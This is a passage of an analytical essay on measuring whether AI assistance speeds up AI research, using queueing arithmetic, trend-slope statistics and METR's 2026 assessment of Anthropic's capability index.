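Here p is the share of time spent on the stages that get faster, and s is the factor by which they speed up. In the example, p is 0.4 and s is 5. Even if coding and analysis took no time at all, the other six days would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 10/6, or 1.67. If AI made these stages ten times as fast instead of five, the total would only fall from 6.8 days to 6.4.

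The training run now takes up 59% of the time. AI can shorten this stage too, for example by making the training code more efficient. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already optimised the code for a company's important experiments, so the remaining gains are likely to be much smaller.

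Other stages can get slower as coding gets faster. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once staff began producing more code. If review in the example took three days instead of one, the total would rise to 8.8 days and most of the gain would disappear. Anthropic has since introduced an automated reviewer that checks every proposed change. A test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Automation can therefore relieve the bottleneck, but those results don't show how much human review it can replace.

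Waiting for people also adds time within a stage. The Rundown AI reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI required human intervention. An agent that gets stuck at midnight may wait eight hours for someone to come in, even if the problem takes five minutes to solve.

The evidence on speed in Anthropic's June essay consists of individual cases. In one, Claude took about two hours to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days of work. An Anthropic employee also says models can implement, test and evaluate ideas about ten times faster than before. Such cases show that some stages of research have become much faster, but calculating the total time from idea to result would also require knowing how long ideas wait for chips, training runs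 and approval.

Cycle time depends on elapsed time, not cumulative hours of work. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Those hours would take one agent 33 days, but twenty agents in parallel less than two, so the cumulative figure alone isn't enough to work out the cycle time. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so it is debatable whether the idea had reached a result good enough to act on.

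### More ideas at once

Researchers can work on other ideas while a model trains, so throughput can rise by more than cycle time falls. In the ten-day example, suppose one researcher does the thinking, coding and analysis, and a colleague does the review. Each idea used to take five days of the researcher's time and now takes 1.8. The researcher can therefore handle 2.8 times as many ideas, although each one reaches a result only 1.47 times as fast. Handling that many ideas requires 2.8 times as many training runs and reviews.

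If chips and reviewers don't keep up, ideas have to queue. Little's law, from the study of queues, relates the two measures:

ideas in progress = throughput × cycle time

All three are averages over a period long enough for the number of ideas in progress to be roughly stable. Suppose a team has 30 ideas in progress and each takes ten days, so it completes three a day. With AI agents, the team has 90 ideas in progress, but each takes fifteen days because of the queues, so it completes six a day. Throughput has doubled, but each idea takes 50% longer.

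Whether this team's research has sped up depends on how much its ideas build on one another. If they are independent, the team now learns twice as much each month. But if a line of research has five steps, each depending on the previous result, it now takes 75 days instead of 50. A developer could therefore report either a doubling or a slowdown, depending on whether it published only throughput or only cycle time.

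The law also shows how much cycle time depends on when measurement starts. Anthropic describes an explosion of new ideas and projects, far more than its staff can pursue. If the team that completes three ideas a day had another 300 waiting on a list, a new idea would wait 100 days before work on it began. Its cycle time would be 110 days if measured from the first proposal, but ten if measured from the start of work. AI that makes ideas easier to generate can lengthen the first figure without affecting the second.

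For its November assessment, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown which stages limit Anthropic's research.

### Abandoned ideas and slow ones

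Many ideas never produce a result, because someone loses interest or a better idea comes along. Leaving them out makes research look faster than it is. The bias is worst for the most recent months, which matter most for checking a new claim. Of the ideas that a team started three weeks ago, only those that took three weeks or less have results today, so their average time will be short even if research hasn't sped up.

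Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they solve it by recording that those patients survived at least until the trial ended. A developer can treat unfinished ideas in the same way. A simpler method is to wait until every idea started in a given month has had, say, 30 days, and then report the share of all those ideas that had a result within that time. Ideas that the team dropped on purpose need their own category, separate from ideas it forgot about, because dropping a bad idea after two days on the basis of a small test is a valuable result.

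The choice of average matters because a few ideas take far longer than the rest. Suppose nine ideas take five days each and the tenth, a test at large scale, takes 60. The median is 5 days and the mean is 10.5. If AI shortens the nine small ones to two days each, the median falls by a factor of 2.5, but the mean falls by a factor of only about 1.35, to 7.8 days. The median describes the typical idea, but the large-scale test may determine what goes into the next model. Little's law works only with the mean. A developer would do best to publish the median along with a figure for the slow end, such as the time within which 90% of ideas finish.

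Cycle time can also fall because people choose different ideas. If half of a team's ideas take two days and half take 20, the mean is 11 days. If AI makes small ideas so convenient that they become 80% of the total, the mean drops to 5.6 days, even though small and large ideas each take as long as before. Comparing cycle times separately for small and large ideas removes this effect.

### Intervals between model releases

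Outsiders don't have a developer's records of ideas and experiments, but they can see when it releases models. If research moves faster, releases might come closer together. Anthropic released seven models in the Opus and Mythos lines from Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 to Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, an average of 35 days apart.

That number depends on which models one counts. The average interval was 56 days within the Opus line and 74 days within the Mythos line. The combined interval is short mainly because Anthropic was developing both lines at the same time. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) also lists Sonnet 5 in June and, by late September, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Counting the Sonnet models shortens the average interval further, so a company that divides its range into more products will appear to speed up.

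The intervals also don't measure how much better each model is. Opus 4.8 came 42 days after Opus 4.7 and scored 1.4 points higher on Anthropic's index. Opus 5 followed 57 days later and scored about six points higher. The second gain was about four times as large, yet the company would appear to have slowed down if judged only by the intervals. Dividing the gain by the interval corrects this, but the result is the slope of the capability index.

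A release date also reflects decisions that have little to do with research speed. Staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release. A company can bring a release forward by weeks if it shortens safety testing or hurries to answer a competitor, or delay it by as much if it becomes more careful. Models that the company keeps for internal use never appear in the record.

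## Noise, delay and how soon a speed-up can be detected

Even with a good capability index, a single developer releases so few models that its rate of improvement is hard to measure quickly. For scores that scatter around a straight line, the standard error of the fitted slope is

SE = σ / √( Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here σ is the residual spread, the typical distance of a score from the line. Each tᵢ is a model's date in years, and t̄ is the mean date. If σ is right, the fitted slope is within two standard errors of the true slope about 95% of the time.

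Anthropic's old trend was 13.6 points a year, so doubling the pace would add another 13.6 points a year to the slope. Assuming a residual spread of 1.5 points, consider a developer that releases three models at equal intervals over three months. The first and last releases are each 0.125 years from the mean date, so the squared distances add up to 0.03125. The standard error of the slope is 1.5 / √0.03125, or about 8.5 points a year. The doubling is then only 1.6 standard errors away from no change, and chance alone could produce a slope that steep. With six models over a year, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points a year, and the doubling is easy to detect because it is more than seven standard errors away from no change.

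| Models | Period | Standard error, points a year | Distance of a doubling | Distance of a 1.3x speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 months | 8.5 | 1.6 standard errors | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3 months | 7.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 12 months | 1.8 | 7.6 | 2.3 |

Measuring for six months instead of three halves the error, while measuring twice as many models within the same three months barely reduces it. Small speed-ups are hard to detect even after a year. Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, and 1.15x would be only about 1.1 standard errors from no change.

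These figures ignore the error in the earlier slope. For a baseline like Anthropic's, with eight models over nearly two years, that error is less than one point a year, so including it would change the figures little. The assumed spread matters more. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with an interval of 4.4 points either way. If every model had an independent error of that size, the spread would be about 2.3 points or more. With a spread of 2.3, a doubling would still be 5 standard errors from no change after a year, but only about 1 after three months.

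Some of this error is common to all the models, though, which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found this pattern in METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

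In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argued that its past trend was steady enough to detect a meaningful departure with only a few models. That is reasonable for a shift in level, since Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above the trend line, nearly four times the spread assumed here. It takes longer to tell whether such a shift is a single jump or the start of a new slope.

### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the scores

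The two-line test appears to give an answer sooner because it requires the new line to start from the old one at the breakpoint. The standard error of the new line's slope is then σ / √(Σ dᵢ²), where dᵢ is the time from the breakpoint to model i. With models one, two and three months after the breakpoint, the standard error is 4.8 points a year, which puts a doubling 2.8 standard errors from no change.

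The extra precision comes from assuming there was no jump. If the three new models are all 3 points above the old trend but improving at exactly the old pace, the joined line has to climb those 3 points within weeks. Its slope then comes out about 15 points a year too high, so a one-time jump looks like the pace more than doubled.

Allowing for a jump in Anthropic's scores at Mythos Preview reduces the estimated increase in their slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with such a jump and got a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one, compared with METR's own figure of 1.9. A jump alone did not fit, because the later models' scores kept moving further from the old trend.

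Picking the breakpoint by looking at the chart adds another error. Suppose someone tries ten dates, each with a 5% chance of showing a bend by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such bend would be 40%. They share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, though still well above 5%. Anthropic's rule of using the three models before the latest one removes most of the freedom to choose a date. But it always places the break very recently, which is why Mythos Preview's ratio ranged so widely, from 1.86 to 4.3.

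It is better to choose the date beforehand, without reference to the scores. For example, one could take the day staff received a new tool and add a delay for it to take effect. dprkay tried this with a date ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview and got a slope ratio of 1.69.

As another safeguard, Epoch AI fits each candidate curve to the early part of the record, checks how well the curve predicts the following six months, then adds a data point and repeats. It also drops observations one at a time to see whether a different curve would come out best. Three of its four metrics showed strong evidence of a speed-up, but several curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little for a reliable test.

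Some bends in a measured trend come from the measuring scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving developer would seem to speed up when its models reached the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down when they left it.

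A breakpoint for the whole industry may be wrong for a single company. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that the industry's 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year but a similar one in late 2025. If so, Anthropic's baseline from March 2024 onwards does not include an earlier speed-up, and a doubling from it is less remarkable than it would be for OpenAI.

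Different analysis choices moved METR's estimate of Anthropic's slope ratio between 1.1 and 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That range is wider than the estimate's 95% confidence interval, which was 1.5 to 2.8 according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A confidence interval covers only the noise that remains after those choices are made.

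### Dates, unreleased models and new sizes

At 13.6 points a year, misdating a model by one month shifts it about 1.1 points relative to the trend. A six-week error shifts it 1.6 points, about as much as the whole residual spread assumed above.

A constant delay between the end of training and release doesn't affect the measured rate of progress, because it shifts every model's date equally, but a changing delay does. If a company cuts its delay from twelve weeks to four over a year, its releases cover 60 weeks of progress in 52 weeks, and its progress appears to have sped up by 15%. Lengthening safety testing has the opposite effect and can hide a real speed-up.

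*How good is Mythos?*, an essay from about a month after Mythos Preview was announced, points out that comparisons usually date a model from the day it goes on general sale. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so the essay had to use the date of its system card, which may make the model look early compared with the rest.

Including unreleased models adds data for the recent period, when data are scarcest. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The internal models rule that out and raise the estimate from about 1.7x to about 1.9x.

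Mixing the two kinds of model works only if their dates mark the same stage of development. Suppose the older models are dated by release and the newest by first internal use, which comes six weeks before release. A one-year window would then contain up to 58 weeks of progress, enough to raise a true 1.7 to a measured 1.9. The result also depends on which version of a model is tested. dprkay believes that two of METR's internal data points are different versions of models that Anthropic later released, with gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between versions. Those gaps equal about three weeks of progress at the new pace and six at the old one.

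New model sizes also make a speed-up harder to detect, since the jump at Mythos Preview may have come partly from its size. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. At the time, Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were a fluke or an unusually large training run, and said that the next one or two big releases would help settle the question.

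Separating the sizes creates another problem, because each line then has fewer models. dprkay's fit without the Mythos models gives a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. At those rates the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones, so at least one of the slopes can't last. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up by learning from Mythos outputs. Some of that catching up would look like faster research in a fit that includes both sizes.

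### Benchmarks that strong models have nearly exhausted

The latest models have the most influence on a new slope and usually have the least certain scores. In the example with three models over three months, the slope depends only on the first and last scores, and a one-point error in the last score changes the slope by 4 points a year.

The formula behind the index explains why top scores are uncertain. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an extra unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A scoring error of one percentage point therefore distorts the estimated ability about 14 times as much near the top as in the middle.

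Only harder tests can fix this, and they are scarce. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Mythos Preview also beat the top human thresholds on every task in an older research set, so Anthropic could no longer use that set to show that the model lacked important skills. The uncertainty can also be lopsided. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval that extends 2.5 points down and 4.4 points up, as one would expect when few tests are hard enough to limit the score from above.

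Time horizons have the same weakness. Todd estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but the longest task in METR's set took 30. In early 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported on the extremely wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR's Becker called "real uncertainty". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

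Flawed problems make high scores even less informative. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI audited 138 of them and found serious flaws in about 82, such as tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed ones would score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which put it ten months ahead of the trend on this benchmark. To reach that score, it must have passed at least 51 of the flawed problems. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that the model had memorised solutions, although Anthropic says that memorisation was not the main reason for the model's improvement.

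If a developer tunes all its models to benchmarks equally, every score rises and the slope doesn't change, but tuning newer models more makes progress look faster. The choice of tests also affects how fast progress looks. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* used published results to estimate the model's score on the public index and found a lead of about one month, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Part of the difference between these leads may come from the comparison group, since the public trend includes competitors that were ahead of Anthropic.

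METR's estimate for Anthropic likewise fell from 1.9x to 1.4x when the fit included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Hard tests that no developer has seen would help decide between these explanations.

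### From a new tool to a better model

Suppose a developer gives its researchers a much better coding agent today. Their work has to pass through several stages before it affects a finished model. The times below are rough guesses, except for the last stage, which is based on the six weeks that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before its release.

| Stage | Improvement to later training | Improvement to pretraining |
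|---|---|---|
| Staff learn to use the tool well | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Small experiments find an improvement | 2 | 2 |
| Larger tests, and combining it with other changes | 3 | 8 |
| Pretraining run | none | 12 |
| Later training stages | 4 | 4 |
| Internal use and safety testing | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 19 weeks | 36 weeks |

Pretraining makes the largest difference to the delay. Forethought also notes that training each new generation could take months, and considers this one of the main obstacles to very rapid AI progress. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining take three to six months to show up. The figure in the table is more than eight months, mainly because it includes learning to use the tool and the wait before release.

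The first improved model is still not enough to show that the pace of progress has changed. If the developer releases a model every ten weeks and its pace of progress has doubled, the third improved model arrives 20 weeks after the first, and the doubling is then about 2.5 standard errors from no change. An outsider would have reasonable evidence about nine months after the tool arrived if the gains came from later training, or about thirteen months after if they came from pretraining. Detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up would require a fourth or fifth improved model, which takes another ten to twenty weeks.

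By the time a speed-up is confirmed, the tools that produced it are out of date. The staff estimates at Anthropic rose from about twofold to about twelvefold within 2026, so a slope confirmed that autumn mostly reflects tools much weaker than those in use at the time. If AI assistance keeps improving, an outcome measure will underestimate its current effect.

The same delay limits what could have caused an earlier change in pace. If Anthropic's pace changed in October 2025, the tools responsible should have been in use by about May 2025. Amodei later put the total speed-up from coding models in the summer of 2025 at only about 5%, so AI assistance is unlikely to have started the change. Cotra likewise thinks the pace may have first picked up for a mixture of reasons, and that AI became the main one later.

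Outside review takes more time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, even though it had access to internal data.

### Early measures and direct measures

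The measures that change first are the least direct evidence of whether models are improving faster. The times here follow from the guesses in the previous table.

| Measure | Earliest movement after a new tool | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Days | People's opinion of their own speed or value | Small samples and ambiguous questions |
| Code merged | 1 to 4 weeks | Activity | Extra code may be worth little |
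| Experiments completed, and cycle time | 4 to 8 weeks | Whether ideas get tested sooner | The share that succeed may fall |
| Retraining old and new recipes | 2 to 3 months | Algorithmic progress | Misses gains that appear only in large models or after pretraining |
| Index, including internal models | 3 to 7 months | Total capability | Few models, and uncertain top scores |
| Index, released models only | 4 to 8 months | Total capability | The same, plus release decisions |

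For the two indices, these are the times to the first improved model, and the months needed to establish a slope come on top.

Retraining is the best compromise for a developer that wants an early answer, because it measures research progress without waiting for a finished model. But the recipes being compared can't be too close together in time. A 10% error in the multiplier becomes a 46% error in the annual rate when the recipes are three months apart, compared with 21% when they are six months apart.

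The order in which the measures change is also evidence of whether a tool caused a speed-up. If a tool speeds up research, completed experiments should rise within weeks, compute multipliers a month or two later, and the index some months after that. A developer that recorded all three could check for this sequence. If the index started rising faster before researchers completed more experiments, the cause was probably something else, such as a larger training run.

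## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the fullest attempt so far to check a claimed speed-up against a developer's own records. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They also saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute spent on each, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

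METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and redact non-public information before publication. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on records of their performance and on what Anthropic staff told it.

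Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question, which has little bearing on the pace of progress. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These are reasons to worry that METR would favour Anthropic, although it isn't obvious whether that would mean raising the estimate or lowering it.

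### The change in slope

METR's main published measurement is the slope of AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them.

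The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

This assumption matters so much because the number of newly solved tasks doesn't show how far a developer's models have advanced. Suppose the models learn to solve 20 new benchmark tasks in one half-year and 40 in the next. They advanced twice as far in the second half-year if the 40 tasks cover twice as wide a range of difficulty as the 20, but only as far as in the first if the two ranges are equally wide. The index alone therefore doesn't establish a doubling. A ratio of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything had changed since October 2025.

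The ratio also falls, to 1.4, when the fit includes models from all developers. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models in the fit, so adding competitors' models changes the rating Anthropic's models get for a given score. METR offers two explanations for the gap. The original fit may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.4 is more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' high scores would then make the benchmarks look easier than they are and understate Anthropic's recent gains, so 1.9 would be more accurate.

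The baseline is also uncertain. METR notes that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points a year is a 1.6x speed-up. However, the newer internal models make a lasting change of slope more plausible than a single jump.

### The overall estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and says that neither 1.3x nor 3x would have been surprising. A year of work would now produce about sixteen months of progress at the old pace if the speedup were 1.3x, or three years if it were 3x.

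The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which someone can state clearly and grade. Anthropic's researchers do many tasks like this, such as fixing a bug or making training code run faster. They also decide which experiment to run next and whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, and benchmarks capture little of that work. METR considers the link between its figures and broader real-world capability uncertain.

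METR based the overall judgement on more than the index. One researcher said that AI assistance now lets people try far more of the experiments that nobody would have bothered with when coding up an idea took a day or two. This should raise experiment throughput, but one person's account isn't enough to tell by how much, or how many of the extra ideas worked. The twelvefold gain that staff report comes from informal Slack polls, in which people used emoji reactions to vote on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

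People still direct the research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. This makes it less likely that the team's expectations led it to see a doubling in ambiguous data.

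### How METR divided the credit

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right, the acceleration must come from better methods, which means that algorithmic progress has sped up.

One large training run could still have produced part of the gain. dprkay first took METR's statement to rule out any jump in training compute at Mythos Preview, then suggested it may mean only that training compute is not doubling faster than before. dprkay reasons that if Mythos Preview was on the compute trend, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 must have been well below it, since they were so much weaker. A chart of each model's training compute would show whether Mythos Preview was above the trend.

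METR's statement also concerns the compute used to train models, not the compute researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that growth in this second kind of compute accounts for much of the speed-up.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace and the causes simply add up, AI contributes 0.8 of the old pace, and without it the company would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before. If the overall speed-up is only 1.3x, AI contributes about a quarter of the old pace, and if it is 3x, AI contributes 1.6 times the old pace. Uncertainty about the overall speed-up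 therefore leaves AI's contribution uncertain by a factor of more than six, even if the 80% share is correct.

Little of the published evidence supports that division. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. The assessment quotes eleven researchers, and by dprkay's count two of them mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other ranked it in the top two. The assessment gives the explanation favoured by a researcher called L only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Interviews like these can reveal causes that a chart would not show, but staff at a fast-growing company may struggle to tell whether a project went quickly because of better tools or because more colleagues were working on it.

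### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The next table shows what readers can still check.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can examine | What is missing |
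|---|---|---|
| AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | A chart of the scores, including internal models | The internal benchmark results behind the scores |
| The true speed-up is about 2x | The index and METR's account of the uncertainty | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes perhaps 80% of it | Quotations from researchers, some with words removed | METR's reasons for the division |
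| No clear bottleneck lies ahead in the next year | The conclusion | Details of the possible bottlenecks and the forecasts |

Readers can partly test the first row. dprkay, for example, redrew METR's chart with alternative trend lines. But readers have to trust METR on the share it credits to AI because, as Cotra notes, the reasons are redacted.

The missing estimates of algorithmic progress matter most. An index combines everything that makes a model better, whereas a direct estimate of compute multipliers would separate the effect of research from that of larger training runs. If Anthropic has compared old and new training recipes at the same scale, outsiders would learn more from one ratio, such as how much faster the multipliers grew in 2026 than in 2024, than from any number of new fits to the index. Competitors could probably copy little from a ratio, since it doesn't reveal the methods.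 Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", but that reason applies much better to a description of a bottleneck and how researchers overcame it than to a ratio.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. His agreement is some reassurance that METR did not badly misread the records, but it doesn't confirm the 80% because he gave no figure.

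Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right about the direction of the evidence, but the redacted material would not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure what to make of it. Readers with the full version could dispute METR's judgement, which would be valuable, but they would still have to interpret ambiguous evidence themselves.

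### Whether reinforcement learning explains the bend

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up and disputes the cause. The comparison is with the industry's speed-up of 2024, which took growth in the best score on the public index from about 8 points a year to about 15, as Epoch AI calculates, around the time that developers began training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. When nostalgebraist separates the trend by company, the 2024 change turns out to be OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such bend until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. The later bend is visible in the public index, without Anthropic's version or any internal models.

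Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were too weak then. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's bend should need a different explanation. Both companies may have had the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it about a year later. Each company has sped up only once. If coding agents had started a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should by now be improving at about four times the original pace, and they are not.

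METR's two firmest findings don't answer this objection. The first is that training compute did not grow faster, but a company can greatly expand reinforcement learning without its total compute growing any faster. Suppose training compute grows fourfold in a year and the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 2% to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 100-fold while total compute stays on trend. The second finding is that the internal models make a one-time jump less plausible, but nostalgebraist expects a lasting change of slope, and OpenAI's slope stayed steep after 2024.

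METR and nostalgebraist may have similar views on how the bend began. METR says that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025. New tools take time to lead to better models, so AI assistance was probably still too weak to have started the change, and reinforcement learning is a better candidate.

The timing of Anthropic's reasoning models fits nostalgebraist's explanation less well. OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the full o1 of December 2024 scores 142.3, a score Anthropic matched with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Both gaps are about five months, but the bend in Anthropic's trend came a year or more after the bend in OpenAI's. nostalgebraist could reply that the scale of reinforcement learning matters more than the date of the first model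 to use it, and that Anthropic may have used it sparingly until the second half of 2025. METR saw the figures needed to check this, but they are not public.

Anthropic's earlier pace is another difficulty. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 on the public index in February 2024, so the rise to Sonnet 4's score amounts to about 13 points a year. This figure is rough because Epoch AI revises old scores as it adds data. Anthropic was already closer to the industry's faster pace of 15 points a year than to its slower pace of 8. If its later bend was the same step that OpenAI had taken, Anthropic started from a much faster pace and ended up well above OpenAI's. nostalgebraist acknowledges part of this, describing Anthropic's slope as a bit higher than OpenAI's both before and after their bends. But nothing about reinforcement learning implies that it should double a company's existing pace.

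### Progress at other developers

Other companies have coding agents too, so if AI assistance were speeding up research generally, the best models across all developers should also have improved faster during 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the highest score rose from 153.1 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 17 points a year, barely above the pace since 2024. Given the uncertainty in both scores, the true pace could be anywhere from about 10 to 24 points a year, which is consistent with a speed-up of around 1.5x but not with a doubling.

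This result supports nostalgebraist's view, but it only extends to June. The strongest evidence that AI speeds up research would come from models trained after staff had used Mythos Preview for several months, and few of those were public by then. Anthropic may also have adopted its own tools sooner or more thoroughly than its competitors adopted theirs.

Later in November, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's pretraining data that did show a recent acceleration, beginning around March 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an explanation that again doesn't require AI assistance. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and then trained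 several larger models in quick succession. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

A company that is catching up should slow down again once it has used up its backlog of ideas. A speedup from reinforcement learning should also partly fade, because reinforcement learning's share of training compute can rise from 2% to 50% only once. After that, its compute can grow little faster than the total. In the earlier example, it would grow 100-fold in the first year but only fourfold in the second. dprkay suspects the share may already be too high to double again. If reinforcement learning started Anthropic's acceleration and its share can no longer grow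 much, something else must be maintaining the pace. AI assistance is the obvious candidate, which fits Cotra's reading of the assessment.

OpenAI's history weakens that argument. nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's progress as roughly steady at the new pace after it sped up in 2024, so the boost from reinforcement learning lasted well beyond a year. Anthropic's acceleration had lasted only a year when METR finished its work.

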